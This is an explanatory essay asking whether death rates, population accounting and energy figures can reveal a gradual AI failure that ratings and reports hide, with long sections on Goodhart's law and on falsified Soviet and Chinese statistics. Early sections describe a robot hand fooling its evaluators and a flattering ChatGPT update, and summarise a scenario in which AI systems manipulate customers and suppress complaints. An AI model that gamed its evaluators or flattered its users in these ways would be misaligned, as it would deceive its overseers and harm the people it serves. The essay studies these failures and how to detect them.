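# Can death rates, energy use and population figures show whether AI is going well when ratings and reports cannot?

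## What is the question, and why would anyone need such a test?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Some researchers expect a slow failure that is harder to see than the familiar sudden catastrophe, in which a powerful machine surprises its makers and takes control. In their accounts, AI systems gradually take over the work of companies, police forces and governments. Satisfaction surveys, company accounts and official statistics stay good while people's real situation gets worse, and by the time anyone is sure of this, nobody can change course. Here, a "looks fine" scenario means any account of this kind.

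Such accounts are hard to test. Suppose a survey finds people more satisfied with their lives than they were ten years ago. One would expect that result if AI were going well, but also in the middle of a "looks fine" failure. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose, for illustration, that good ratings have a 90% chance of appearing in a healthy world and the same chance in a failing one. The ratio is then 1, and someone who began with odds of ten to one on the healthy world still has those odds after reading the survey. Good ratings are evidence against failures that would have made people visibly miserable, but they can't distinguish a healthy world from one that only looks healthy.

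Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, press a complaint of this sort against a different target, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. A theory with predictions about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones is, they write, "functionally unfalsifiable". They compare it to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies are consistent with a plot to poison everyone, but without some specific sign of a plot the suspicion is implausible. (The three founded an AI company, and they open by noting that critics expect their work to destroy the world.)

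The complaint doesn't show that any particular theory is false, since a real danger may give no early warning. But it is reasonable to ask anyone who holds such a theory what early signs to look for. This should be easier to answer for a slow failure than for a sudden one, because trouble that builds up over years inside ordinary institutions should leave something to measure along the way. The test needs a measure that would differ between a healthy world and a failing one. The candidates are physical and demographic: deaths, births, energy use, and physical capital such as buildings, machines and power stations.

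### Measures that stand in for something else

A proxy is a measure that people use in place of the thing they care about. For example, a school cares whether its pupils learn history, but it measures their exam marks because marks are easy to collect.

Some proxies are soft indicators, meaning ratings, opinions or self-reports. Anyone can raise a soft indicator by changing what people say or believe. A hotel manager who wants better guest scores can repair the rooms, or can simply ask guests for top marks. Hard indicators measure physical or demographic facts that are hard to falsify and that leave traces in several independent records. Death is the standard example. It produces a body, a doctor's certificate, an entry in a register, an end to pension payments and perhaps an insurance claim, and anyone who wants to hide it has to deal with all of these. Many official statistics fall between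 the two. A count of reported crimes refers to real events, but officials decide which events to count and how to classify them.

A number can mislead in two ways. Suppose a bus company pays its drivers for punctuality. A driver who writes down a false arrival time is misreporting. If the driver instead skips stops to arrive on time, leaving passengers behind, that is gaming, because the recorded time is true but the driver achieved it in a way that defeats its purpose.

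Both problems get worse when rewards depend on the number. A measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people or machines are rewarded for raising it. This tendency is now called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. For example, teachers who drill pupils on old history exams can raise their marks without teaching them any more history.

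Let M be the proxy and V the thing it stands for. In ordinary cases, M and V may be positively correlated. But if someone searches every available policy for the one with the highest expected M, that policy is not guaranteed to have the highest expected V, because the search can reach new cases and change behaviour in ways the old correlation didn't cover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out the argument in this form and adds that some proxies never become harmful, and that pushing harder on one does not always lower V.

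How badly a proxy fails under selection seems to depend on the extreme values of the goal and of the proxy's error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers only the cases with the highest proxy scores and tracks the correlation between proxy and goal as that top fraction shrinks towards zero. If the goal produces more extreme values than the error does, harder selection keeps helping. As the error's extremes grow relative to the goal's, the correlation falls to zero and further selection achieves nothing. In the worst settings the correlation turns negative, and selecting harder does damage. For example, picking the restaurants with the highest online ratings works if those ratings come from very good cooking, but if bought reviews can raise a rating higher than any cook can, the top of the list fills up with restaurants that buy reviews.

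People used to look at ratings after a product was finished, but much of AI now uses them to make the product. Training on human feedback (often called RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback) means adjusting an AI model so that people, or a model of their judgments, rate its answers higher. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), from OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, gives an early description of the method, in which a simulated robot learns to do a backflip. The robot begins by moving at random. Now and then a person watches two short clips of it and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. The software builds a model of what the person seems to want, trains the robot to score well on that model, and selects new pairs of clips where it is least certain for the person to compare. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less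 than an hour of a person's time, and the result was more elegant than anyone had managed by specifying the goal by hand.

The same post describes a small "looks fine" failure. The researchers wanted a robot hand to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to the evaluator to be holding it. Adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge fixed this problem, but the general worry remains. *When Your AIs Deceive You* argues that if bad behaviour can look better to evaluators than it is, this kind of training can reward it. Evaluators' judgements can also change. In the human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people's preferences between behaviours depended on what they believed the system could do, and simple interventions shifted those beliefs.

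In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT exposed millions of people to a model that flattered them, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signals, and it thinks this weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Before launch, the standard tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but a few expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results and user feedback, released the update, and began withdrawing it three days later. The testers' warning was also a soft indicator, and a vague one, but nobody had trained the model to please them. This suggests that soft indicators are less of a problem on their own than when a model is rewarded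 for doing well on them.

### What Christiano predicted

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 robot post, drew the larger conclusion in *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes two ways for AI to go wrong. Part I, "You get what you measure", describes a slow failure. Part II describes systems that seek influence and may cause a sudden breakdown.

He starts from an asymmetry. Somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whatever works, because a vote is easy to count and arrives soon. Somebody who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would make the society he hopes for can't proceed like that. No quick result comes back to learn from, so the helper has to understand what they are doing. Christiano gives five pairs of this kind, with the easily measured goal first:

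- persuading someone, against helping them find out what is true;
- making someone feel less uncertain, against giving them more knowledge;
- raising reported life satisfaction, against helping people live good lives;
- reducing reported crimes, against preventing crime;
- increasing wealth on paper, against increasing real control over resources.

People already find the first goal in each pair easier to pursue. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the difference because it can search an enormous number of strategies for ones that raise the measured quantity, while careful human reasoning about what we want stays roughly as strong as it was. In his scenario, society keeps steering by proxies, which over time stop matching what they stood for. Profit is the measure of how well companies serve customers, but companies eventually make it mostly by manipulating customers, capturing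 regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable firms, while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money has had an effect. Police forces reduce complaints and raise the reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing the complaints.

People notice some of these problems and fix them by improving a proxy or forbidding an abuse, and for a while this works. Then the system becomes too complicated for people to reason about unaided, so they leave the fixes to trial and error as well, which also optimizes for something easy to measure. *What failure looks like* says there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

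Christiano writes that some countries may try to slow down, but that they will fall behind economically and militarily. He adds that to "appear to be prosperous" is itself one of the easily measured goals that the system is optimising. On this account, the signs of prosperity are under the same pressure as the crime figures. A test based on national income or consumer confidence would therefore rely on measures that a very capable optimiser is pushing upwards.

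Two other remarks complicate the picture. Christiano expects that "people really will be getting richer for a while", which means that some of the good news would be true. He also expects many ordinary people to have a vague sense that something has gone wrong, and large populist movements to follow from it. So his world is not one of universal contentment, and a careful survey might pick up the unease. The post is an argument from how optimisation works, with no data and no dates, and Christiano himself grants that any precise picture of catastrophe is unlikely to be right. (He told a more detailed story in 2021, and later writers on "gradual disempowerment", the piecemeal loss of human influence, describe something similar.)

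Hard indicators could help with some items on his list but probably not with others. Death records might show that lives reported as good are actually bad, at least when they are bad enough to be short. Counts of the dead and wounded might show where actual crime differs from reported crime. Energy and capital figures can show that the factories behind the paper wealth exist, but not who decides what they make. No physical measure comes to mind for distinguishing truth from persuasion, or knowledge from a feeling of certainty.

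### Reported crime and crime

One of the five pairs has a recent real case. The police department of Washington, D.C., publishes daily counts for nine categories of felony. *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, draws on interviews with eight current and suspended district commanders, who described heavy pressure from the police chief to keep those counts low. One commander recalled a shooting in which nobody was hit. The commander had reported it to superiors as an assault with a dangerous weapon, which the public count includes, and was told to record it as endangerment with a firearm, which the count excludes.

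The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) found that the department had closed its independent review unit around 2013 and never replaced it. Checking then fell to the district commanders and their supervisors, who also had to answer for the numbers. The inspectors did not set out to establish whether past figures were false, and Associated Press' *Washington crime stats system experienced a ‘systemic breakdown’ of internal controls* (2026) notes that their report did not indicate fraud or intent. A separate inquiry by the US attorney's office did find that a significant number of reports had been misclassified in ways that made crime look lower, but neither that inquiry nor the House committee found grounds for criminal charges.

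So the reported measure was open to manipulation, and quite possibly somebody manipulated it. Homicides are the obvious check on whether crime in fact got worse, since a killing is difficult to record as a lesser crime. Straight Arrow News' *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat controversy* gives 274 homicides in 2023, 187 in 2024 and 128 in 2025. The 2025 fall was 32%, close to the drop of nearly a third in violent crime that the department had announced. Homicides are a small share of violent crime and don't show how many assaults there were, but they did fall along with the doubtful figures.

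Even homicide counts can be faked, though with difficulty. Chicago magazine described the case of Tiara Groves, who, according to a retired detective, had been found gagged and tied to a chair. The Chicago police reclassified her death as noncriminal less than two weeks before the city closed its homicide count for 2013. Her death stayed on record after the change, which is one reason to prefer counts of all deaths to counts of murders.

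### Two claims

Here, a gap means that a soft or reported measure holds steady or improves while an independent hard indicator of the same thing gets worse. Washington's measure was suspect, but the homicide figures show no gap.

Testing "looks fine" scenarios with death rates and energy figures rests on two claims. The first is that hard indicators resist manipulation better than ratings and reports do. The second is that a "looks fine" failure would tend to produce a gap between the hard indicators and the ratings and reports, while a healthy world mostly would not. Either claim could be true without the other.

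Even if nobody could fake a death register, it might not show that AI is going badly, because the failure might not kill anyone until very late. A population could live to ninety in comfort after losing all say over where its society is going. Its survey results and mortality figures would both be good, and both would be accurate. A demographer who proved that no government had ever managed to hide a famine would have shown that death figures are hard to fake, but would still need to argue that this kind of failure changes them. Death rates and survey results can also diverge for harmless reasons. In an ageing country, deaths per thousand people rise even if everyone is healthier and happier than their parents were at the same age.

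Now suppose instead that the failure does shorten lives while ratings stay high, as in the second claim, but the automated offices that write the positive reports also issue the death certificates, run the register and pay the pensions. Ratings and actual lifespans would then diverge, but the published figures would not show it. An investigator would see good ratings and good death rates and conclude that all was well.

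## What makes an indicator hard to fake?

A government, or the software that runs its offices, could easily enter half the true number of deaths in a table. Changing all the other records to match would be harder, and how much harder varies greatly from one indicator to another.

Electricity use is hard to misreport, because the meter moves only when current flows and the customer can read it too. But it is easy to game, because a manager with a target for industrial electricity use can run heaters in an empty factory and the reading will be correct. Self-reported diets are hard to game if the aim is for people to eat less, since nobody can lower the true figure without eating less. But Manheim (2020) points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that such reports are inaccurate and easy to falsify. To judge how exposed a measure is to misreporting, he suggests asking who has access to the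 data and could change it. Its exposure to gaming depends on whether anybody could move the true number without doing any good.

### What a false number costs

A number is harder to misreport when it records something physical, because an inspector can look at a power station, a newborn child or a grave. If a survey reports an average satisfaction of 8 out of 10, an inspector can repeat the survey but can't observe the satisfaction directly.

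An indicator is also harder to fake if its definition leaves little room for choice. The Washington shooting dropped out of the public count when it was reclassified as "endangerment with a firearm", although no one denied that a gun had been fired. Death leaves much less room for choice, because a person is either alive or not. Cause of death leaves more, as the Chicago reclassification showed.

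An indicator is also harder to fake when several people keep the record and they don't all answer to the same boss. In Washington, the commanders who checked the crime figures were also held responsible for them. Seidman and Couzens made a similar complaint about the FBI's crime statistics decades earlier, in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*. They concluded that the statistics were poor measures of the amount of crime. They also concluded that the statistics were not notably "non-reactive" (unaffected by the act of measuring), even though police departments collect them in the ordinary course of their work.

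An indicator is harder to fake when what it measures leaves lasting traces, because someone can check it later. Investigators can still count graves, compare old pension lists and ask families about deaths from ten years ago, but they can't go back and measure how people felt then. Later checks matter because someone who falsifies a number often needs people to believe it only until the next election or bonus.

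Finally, some numbers have to add up with others. For populations, the equation is:

> next year's population = this year's population + births − deaths + net migration

A country of 100 million people that has 1.5 million births, 2 million deaths and no migration in a year will end the year with 99.5 million people. If officials report only 1 million deaths, the published figures imply a population of 100.5 million, which counts a million dead people as alive. Some of them are children who should be on school rolls. Most are old, so either somebody collects their pensions or the pension office stops paying and its own files show the deaths. Every later census also has to include them to stay consistent with the false figures. If officials underreport deaths by the same amount for ten years, the population figures will include about 10 million people who don't exist, many of them implausibly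 old.

The officials could try to cover up the missing deaths in three ways. They could hide a million births as well. The reported population would then be 100 + 0.5 − 1 = 99.5 million, which is correct, but a few years later a million children would start school without birth records. The officials could instead claim that a million people emigrated. That would also balance the equation, and only other countries' arrival records would contradict it. Or they could report the missing deaths late, adding 200,000 a year for the next five years, after which the totals would be correct again. So the equation is much more useful for detecting a lie that builds up over time than for showing exactly when people died.

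One falsification passes the test completely. If a hospital records a newborn's death as a stillbirth, it removes one birth and one death, and the population total doesn't change. (Some researchers suspect that this has flattered Cuba's infant mortality figures.)

Since the 1960 census, the US Census Bureau (2020) has checked its head count against the population equation, which takes births, subtracts deaths, adds immigration and subtracts emigration. Demographers at Princeton University had developed the method to estimate the error in the 1950 census. The bureau publishes its estimate before it knows the new count, so nobody can adjust the estimate to match. For people aged 75 and over, whose birth records have gaps, it uses enrolment in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. *Preliminary Assessment of Aspect of 2020 Census Quality via Demographic Analysis*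 (Citro, 2021) gives the estimates for 2020 as 330.7 million (low), 332.6 million (middle) and 335.5 million (high). The census counted 331.4 million, about 0.4% below the middle estimate.

The low and high estimates of the U.S. population differ by 4.8 million people, or about 1.4% of the population. Most of the uncertainty comes from the Census Bureau's estimates of the foreign-born population. Births and deaths contribute little, because American records of both are very complete. In a country of 100 million, the same percentage would be about 1.4 million people, so a million invented people could go undetected for a year, but three million could not.

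Demographers can also run the check in the other direction and estimate how many deaths a register has missed. IUSSP's *The Generalized Growth Balance Method*, from a manual by the international association of demographers, describes how to do this by comparing two censuses with the deaths recorded between them. Suppose that 3 million people turned 60 between the censuses and that the population over 60 grew by 1 million. If nobody migrated, 2 million people over 60 must have died. If only 1 million of those deaths were registered, the register has missed half. The real method makes this comparison at many ages, and it still depends on there being no migration. It is valuable in poorer countries, many of which register only a fraction of their deaths, but a death count is hard to fake only where deaths are properly registered.

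All of these checks also depend on different people keeping the records, which would not be the case in the automated offices imagined earlier. Human clerks would have to forge an enormous number of entries to make a false set of records agree. Software that already maintained the death register, the pensions, the school rolls and the census could do it with much less effort. But visits to the listed addresses would still reveal that a million recorded people did not exist.

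### The same test for electricity

Electricity has an equation of its own:

> generation = use + losses + net exports

Suppose a country generates 100 units of electricity in a year. Customers use 85, the wires lose 7 as heat, and neighbouring countries buy the remaining 8. The government wants to show industrial growth, so it reports generating 110. It then has to record the ten extra units as use, exports or losses. If it adds them to use, the utilities have to show bills that nobody paid. If it adds them to exports, the neighbours' meters will show a lower figure. Adding them to losses is easiest, but losses would then rise from 7% to about 15% of generation, which any engineer would notice. The power stations would also have burned too little fuel to generate 110 units.

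Migration in the population equation and losses in the electricity equation are the least certain terms, so they are the best places to hide an error. But an invented citizen has to stay in the records for decades, while nobody has to account next year for electricity that customers supposedly used this year, and only paperwork remains as evidence of that use.

### Four ways for a true number to mislead

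A balanced equation doesn't prevent gaming, because the energy equation still balances when an empty factory runs heaters just to raise its energy use. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can fail. All four apply to both death rates and satisfaction scores, but to very different degrees.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so picking the highest scores also favors errors that happen to raise the score. If goal and error vary equally and both follow a normal distribution, a town that scores 2 points above average on satisfaction is, on average, truly only 1 point above. Death counts in small places have the same problem. A village that expects two deaths a year will sometimes have none by chance, which doesn't show that it is unusually healthy. In a nation with 2 million independent deaths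 a year, chance typically moves the total by only about 1,400, or 0.07%. The population's mix of ages is a more serious source of error.

Selection does the most harm when errors can be extreme, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds. Independent records also help here because they limit how large the errors can be. A survey firm can report any satisfaction score, but a death rate that is too far from the truth will conflict with other records.

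Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low above the speeds they were designed for. A rise in satisfaction from 6 to 7 probably means people are happier, but if 99% of citizens give their government full marks, the most likely explanation is fear. For death rates, the relationship holds over a wide range because most things that shorten lives are also bad in other ways. It could break down in a society that kept dying people on machines for months or confined everyone at home to prevent accidents.

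Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a measure in a way that changes how it relates to the goal. In the simplest case, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, a teacher alters the grades and the pupils learn nothing. This is misreporting, and the defences already described apply. Causal Goodhart can also occur without lying. Long life and prosperity usually go together, so a low death rate is some evidence of prosperity. If a government spends heavily on keeping frail people alive and neglects everything else, people do live longer, but the low death rate becomes weaker evidence of prosperity. Similarly, a company can raise its survey scores by giving customers a free drink just beforehand, which may benefit them much less than the scores suggest.

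Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. In the standard example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras. A hospital paid for a low death rate can turn away the sickest patients or send the dying home. Its own figures improve, but the patients still die somewhere, so the national total doesn't fall. This is a good reason to prefer totals for whole populations to figures for single institutions. Satisfaction scores lack this protection, because when a company surveys only its happiest customers, no other survey has to count the unhappy ones.

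Campbell's law is named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, who argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort what it is meant to monitor. Part of his evidence came from Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while for a long time hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

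If Campbell was right, how well an indicator resists faking depends partly on how much anyone has to gain from it. Death registers have been fairly free of tampering in many countries partly because few careers depended on the total. If a government announced that it would judge AI by the death rate, people, and perhaps AI systems, would have a new reason to tamper with the figure.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of the four categories, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional category doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The first objection matters here because "adversarial" covers both a hospital that forges death certificates and one that turns away dying patients, although an auditor would catch only the forgery.

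### When does pushing on a proxy do harm?

Even an honest and accurate measure can be a bad target. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth asks when this happens, starting from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the world has many features that matter, and the proxy (the measure used as a target) includes only some of them. All the features compete for limited resources. As long as any resources go to a feature the proxy leaves out, someone can raise the proxy by moving them to a feature it includes. If this continues to the end, every feature outside the proxy falls to its lowest possible level.

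In Neth's example, the features are happiness and beauty, we care about their sum, and the proxy is happiness alone. The highest total that resources allow is about 6.64, with about 3.32 of each. Suppose the world starts with 3 of each, a total of 6. Maximising happiness raises it to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to 0, so the total falls to 4.25. But if the world starts with 2 of each, a total of 4, maximising happiness raises the total slightly, to the same 4.25.

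Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relied on a technical condition to derive the harm from maximising a proxy. Neth objects that this condition rules out any scale of value with a limit to how bad things can get, and he proposes two other conditions. "Minimal Balance" holds if every best achievable state keeps at least one unmeasured feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy can then never produce the best outcome. "Actual Balance" is stronger. It holds if some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves us worse off than if we had done nothing.

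Actual Balance seems plausible for death rates in any country where people have some freedom or privacy to lose. A system that cared only about preventing deaths would sacrifice both whenever doing so saved a life. So being hard to fake doesn't make death counts a good target. Neth's results cover the end of the process, not how soon the damage begins, and he accepts that proxies can improve things for a while. One remedy he considers is to stop as soon as things seem to be getting worse, which requires evidence from something other than the proxy. When the target is satisfaction, that evidence could come from a death rate that nobody is trying to improve.

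### Costly signals and physical limits

Biologists face a related problem in explaining why many animal signals are reliable, even though animals often gain by looking stronger or healthier than they are. One explanation is that faking a signal would harm the animal too much. A peacock's huge tail is a burden, and a sick bird that grew one would starve or get eaten. The other explanation is physical constraint. John Maynard Smith and David Harper use the word "index" for a signal that an animal cannot fake because its strength depends causally on the quality it shows. In *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty* (2014), Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry contrast signals that are too harmful to the animal to fake with signals that cannot be faked.

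An index can take very little effort to produce. *Costly signalling theories* (Fraser, 2011) describes funnel-web spiders that settle disputes over territory by plucking the web. A heavier spider shakes the web more, and a spider that faces a rival more than 10% bigger withdraws without a fight. Plucking takes almost no energy, but a light spider can't shake the web as much as a heavy one can.

Fraser also argues that, where cost keeps signals honest, the relevant cost is the extra cost of lying, so an honest signal can be free. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested this with 196 students in Budapest. A computer secretly made some students "high-quality" or "low-quality" senders, and other students decided which senders should get a prize of 1,200 forints. In the crucial treatments, the stronger of two signals cost low-quality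 senders 1,500 forints more than the weaker one, so lying cost more than the prize. High-quality senders paid only 200 more. This difference did far more to keep signals honest than what honest senders paid, and honesty remained very high even when the experimenters paid honest senders to use the strong signal.

An expensive measurement isn't necessarily trustworthy. A satisfaction survey with 100,000 interviews costs a lot to run, but changing the average afterwards takes almost no effort. A doctor can register a death in a few minutes, but hiding one can take years of forged paperwork.

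Some indicators will probably stay hard to fake for longer than others. If false records are rare only because forging them takes so much work, AI can make them common by doing the work. Physical limits don't weaken in this way, though they leave some room for distortion. Red deer stags lower their larynx as they roar, which makes them sound bigger. But according to *Roaring High and Low*, a Scottish stag's roar is still an honest indication of his size when his larynx is fully lowered. Life support can similarly distort the death count by postponing many deaths for weeks, but it can't keep a dying population alive for decades.

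It also helps to distinguish signals from cues. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an injured deer whose limp helps a wolf pick it out as easy prey. The limp is a cue because the deer gains nothing from it. Deaths, births and electricity use are mostly cues in this sense, because they happen for reasons unrelated to the statistics. They become more like signals once somebody gets a reward for them.

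The table below gives rough scores for a country with complete registers and separate record-keepers. GDP gets only a partial score for its accounting identity, which says that output, income and spending should come to the same total, because a single statistical office usually reconciles the three figures. Capital stock scores low on definition because statisticians mostly estimate it from past investment and assumed wear. Satellite images of lights at night provide some independent confirmation of electricity figures. Births are hard to misreport, but a government can raise them without improving people's lives, for example by banning contraception.

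| Indicator | Physical event | Narrow definition | Independent records | Lasting traces | Identity that must balance | Resists gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction ratings | weak | weak | partial | weak | weak | weak |
| Reported crime | partial | weak | partial | partial | weak | weak |
| GDP | partial | weak | partial | partial | partial | weak |
| Deaths | strong | strong | strong | strong | strong | partial |
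| Births | strong | partial | strong | strong | strong | weak |
| Capital stock | strong | weak | partial | strong | partial | weak |
| Electricity use | strong | strong | partial | weak | strong | weak |

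## Have death and population figures survived political pressure?

Death figures scored well in the table above, but the scores assumed complete registers and separate record-keepers. Some governments have had strong reasons to hide deaths while controlling every office that recorded them.

### The Soviet census of 1937

In January 1934 Joseph Stalin told a Communist Party congress that the Soviet population had reached 168 million. A famine had killed millions of people over the previous two years, and the government denied it. Census takers counted 162 million people on 6 January 1937. That was 15 million more than in 1926 but 6 million fewer than Stalin had announced, even before allowing for growth since his speech. As the population equation implies, the deaths left out of Stalin's total showed up as a shortfall in the next count.

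The government declared the 1937 census harmful, arrested the people who had run it and later shot some of them. The census had also asked about religion, and most people who answered said they were believers. A replacement census in January 1939 reported 170.6 million. Officials had padded that total, though later estimates from the archives suggest they added only 1% or 2%. The 1937 results stayed secret for about fifty years.

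After the Second World War, the Soviet government published no new population statistics for a decade. Most Western experts put the population at 215 to 220 million. In June 1956, three years after Stalin's death, the government announced that it was 200.2 million. By withholding figures rather than publishing new false ones, it had led outsiders to overestimate the population by 15 to 20 million, which hid much of the war's toll on the population.

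### China's famine

In 1958 China's government forced farmers into large communes and demanded huge increases in output. Local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for that year and later cut the figure to 250 million, but the accepted figure today is about 200 million. The government took grain from the villages as if the inflated reports were true, and kept exporting some of it while people starved. The famine was at its worst from 1959 to 1961.

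Very little demographic data left China at the time. The country had taken a census in 1953 and took another in 1964, but it kept the detailed results of the second secret until the early 1980s, when it released them along with yearly death rates. It held a new census in 1982, and in the same year interviewers asked roughly 300,000 women when each of their children was born.

Demographers can estimate deaths without the death register by using censuses and birth histories, in which women report the children they have had. China's 1953 and 1964 censuses counted about 583 million and 695 million people, a rise of 112 million. Suppose, for illustration, that the birth histories imply 240 million births between the two counts and that hardly anyone migrated. Then about 128 million people must have died. This total covers eleven years and doesn't show when people died. To estimate the timing,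 demographers used the registrars' yearly figures, which are too low but have an obvious peak in 1960.

China's official death rate was 10.8 per thousand in 1957 and 25.4 in 1960. If the 1957 rate had continued, about 15 million fewer people would have died from 1958 to 1961, so even the official figures show a catastrophe. In 1984, after correcting for unregistered deaths, the demographer Ansley Coale estimated about 27 million excess deaths, and Basil Ashton and colleagues estimated about 30 million the same year. Later estimates range from about 15 million to 45 million, partly because researchers disagree about how many deaths went unregistered and how many people would have died anyway.

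The truth took more than twenty years to come out, but it would have been very hard to suppress, because mothers in 1982 could still remember their children even if an official in 1960 had written down a false harvest or left a death out of the register.

### The Soviet infants

In 1960 the Soviet Union's reported infant mortality rate, the number of children who die before their first birthday for every 1,000 live births, was lower than Italy's or Austria's, as Nicholas Eberstadt wrote in The New York Review of Books. Figures like this supported Soviet claims that socialism was the better system. Between 1970 and 1975 the reported rate rose by more than a third, which embarrassed the government, and the statistical agency then stopped publishing it. Detailed mortality figures of every kind stayed almost completely secret until 1986.

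According to Reaction's *Russia's dire demographic situation exposes a deeply dysfunctional society*, the French academic Emmanuel Todd looked at infant mortality and suicide instead of economic output and military strength, and in 1976 he predicted that the Soviet Union would dissolve within ten, twenty or thirty years. It lasted fifteen more years. Some critics call this a lucky guess. One correct prediction with a thirty-year window is weak evidence for a method, and the evidence on suicide was poor because Soviet statistics did not officially recognise it. But Todd did look at figures that most experts on Soviet power were ignoring.

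Davis and Feshbach (1980), in *Rising infant mortality in the U.S.S.R. in the 1970's*, reconstructed the Soviet infant mortality trend after publication of the figures had stopped. They calculated national rates for 1975 and 1976 using only data that Soviet sources had released, much of it scattered. They found that changes in the mix of births, such as younger mothers or more births in republics with high infant mortality, explained little of the rise. They blamed factors including drinking and smoking among mothers, repeated abortions, influenza and poor medical care. Feshbach later estimated that the rate might be as high as 40 per thousand, when Western Europe and the United States were below 13.

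Within about five years, two researchers abroad had largely worked out the unpublished infant death rate. But this was the official rate, and it was still unclear whether more infants were really dying.

### Better records can look like worse health

Anderson and Silver (1986) argued in *Infant Mortality in the Soviet Union* that the evidence for a real increase in infant mortality since 1971 was weak. Where registration is poor, a baby who dies soon after birth may never be recorded as either a birth or a death. Because deaths are much rarer than births, these omissions lower the reported death rate a lot, and better registration raises it again even if no more babies die.

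Suppose 1,000 babies are born in a district every year and 40 of them die as infants. At first, registrars miss both the birth and the death of 15 of those 40, so they record 985 births and 25 deaths, a rate of 25.4 per thousand. A few years later they miss only 5, so they record 995 births and 35 deaths, a rate of 35.2. Reported infant mortality has risen by 39%, about as much as in the Soviet figures, although the same number of babies died each year.

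The pattern of the Soviet rise fits this explanation quite well. *Infant mortality in the USSR* (1989), an article in a Soviet paediatric journal, puts the increase between 1972 and 1976 at 23.6% in towns and 55.5% in the countryside, where records were worse. Velkoff found in *Trends and differentials in infant mortality in the Soviet Union* that the increases were largest in the least developed republics, especially in Central Asia, where under-reporting was most likely. In the early 1950s the official rural rate was lower than the urban one, which is hard to believe because rural clinics were much worse.

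Anderson and Silver (1997), in *Issues of Data Quality in Assessing Mortality Trends and Levels*, note that many infants were recorded as dying in their thirteenth month, just too late to count towards infant mortality. The Soviet Union also reported its fewest infant deaths in December and its most in January, which suggests that some officials moved December deaths into the next year's figures. They find strong signs both that registration was improving and that local officials deliberately falsified figures. They think true infant mortality in parts of Central Asia and its neighbours had once been three or four times the reported rate.

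The Soviet definition also lowered the reported infant mortality rate. Soviet statisticians left out very small and premature babies who died within seven days, although the World Health Organization (WHO) counts them if they were born alive. Anderson and Silver calculated that the Soviet rate had to be raised by 22–25% to correct for this alone. When the three Baltic states switched to something close to the WHO definition in 1991, their reported rates rose by about 23%.

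In an article attached to the CIA's *Notes on "Some Causes of Rising Mortality in the USSR"* (1982), a Soviet demographic writer using the pseudonym Maksudov tried to estimate how much of the reported rise in infant mortality was real. He calculated that the reported rate in Central Asia and the Caucasus had stayed flat for twelve years and then risen by half in four, which he found suspicious. He assumed instead that infant mortality there had really risen by about 10%, as in Russia and Ukraine. On that assumption, the national rate had risen by only 10–15%, but it had been much higher all along than officials admitted. His argument is partly circular, but the CIA analyst who criticised the rest of the article also thought that better reporting could explain much of the rise.

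### Heights and grown men

After the Soviet Union collapsed and researchers could use its archives, Brainerd (2003), in *Reassessing the Standard of Living in the Soviet Union*, collected the handwritten forms on which officials had tabulated deaths by region. She looked first at places where registration had been good for decades, because infant mortality shouldn't have risen there if better records explained the whole increase. In the city of Moscow it rose 14% between 1971 and 1975, from 20.8 to 23.7 per thousand, but her figures also show a rise of only 1.4% in Leningrad (now St Petersburg) and a slight fall in the region around Moscow. Together, these figures suggest that some of the increase was real, but much less than the published increase of a third.

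Brainerd also used measurements that did not depend on the registration of births and deaths. Soviet public health researchers had been measuring schoolchildren since the 1950s, and children who are ill or badly fed grow less. The average sixteen-year-old boy in Moscow was at the 43rd percentile of American heights in 1969 and at the 34th in 1976, while girls fell from the 48th to the 37th. The surveys typically covered only about 100 children of each sex at each age, so one city's figures could be due to chance. But child growth slowed or stopped in many regions at about this time, average birth weights began to fall around 1970, and men born in the later 1970s grew up slightly shorter than those born at the start of the decade.

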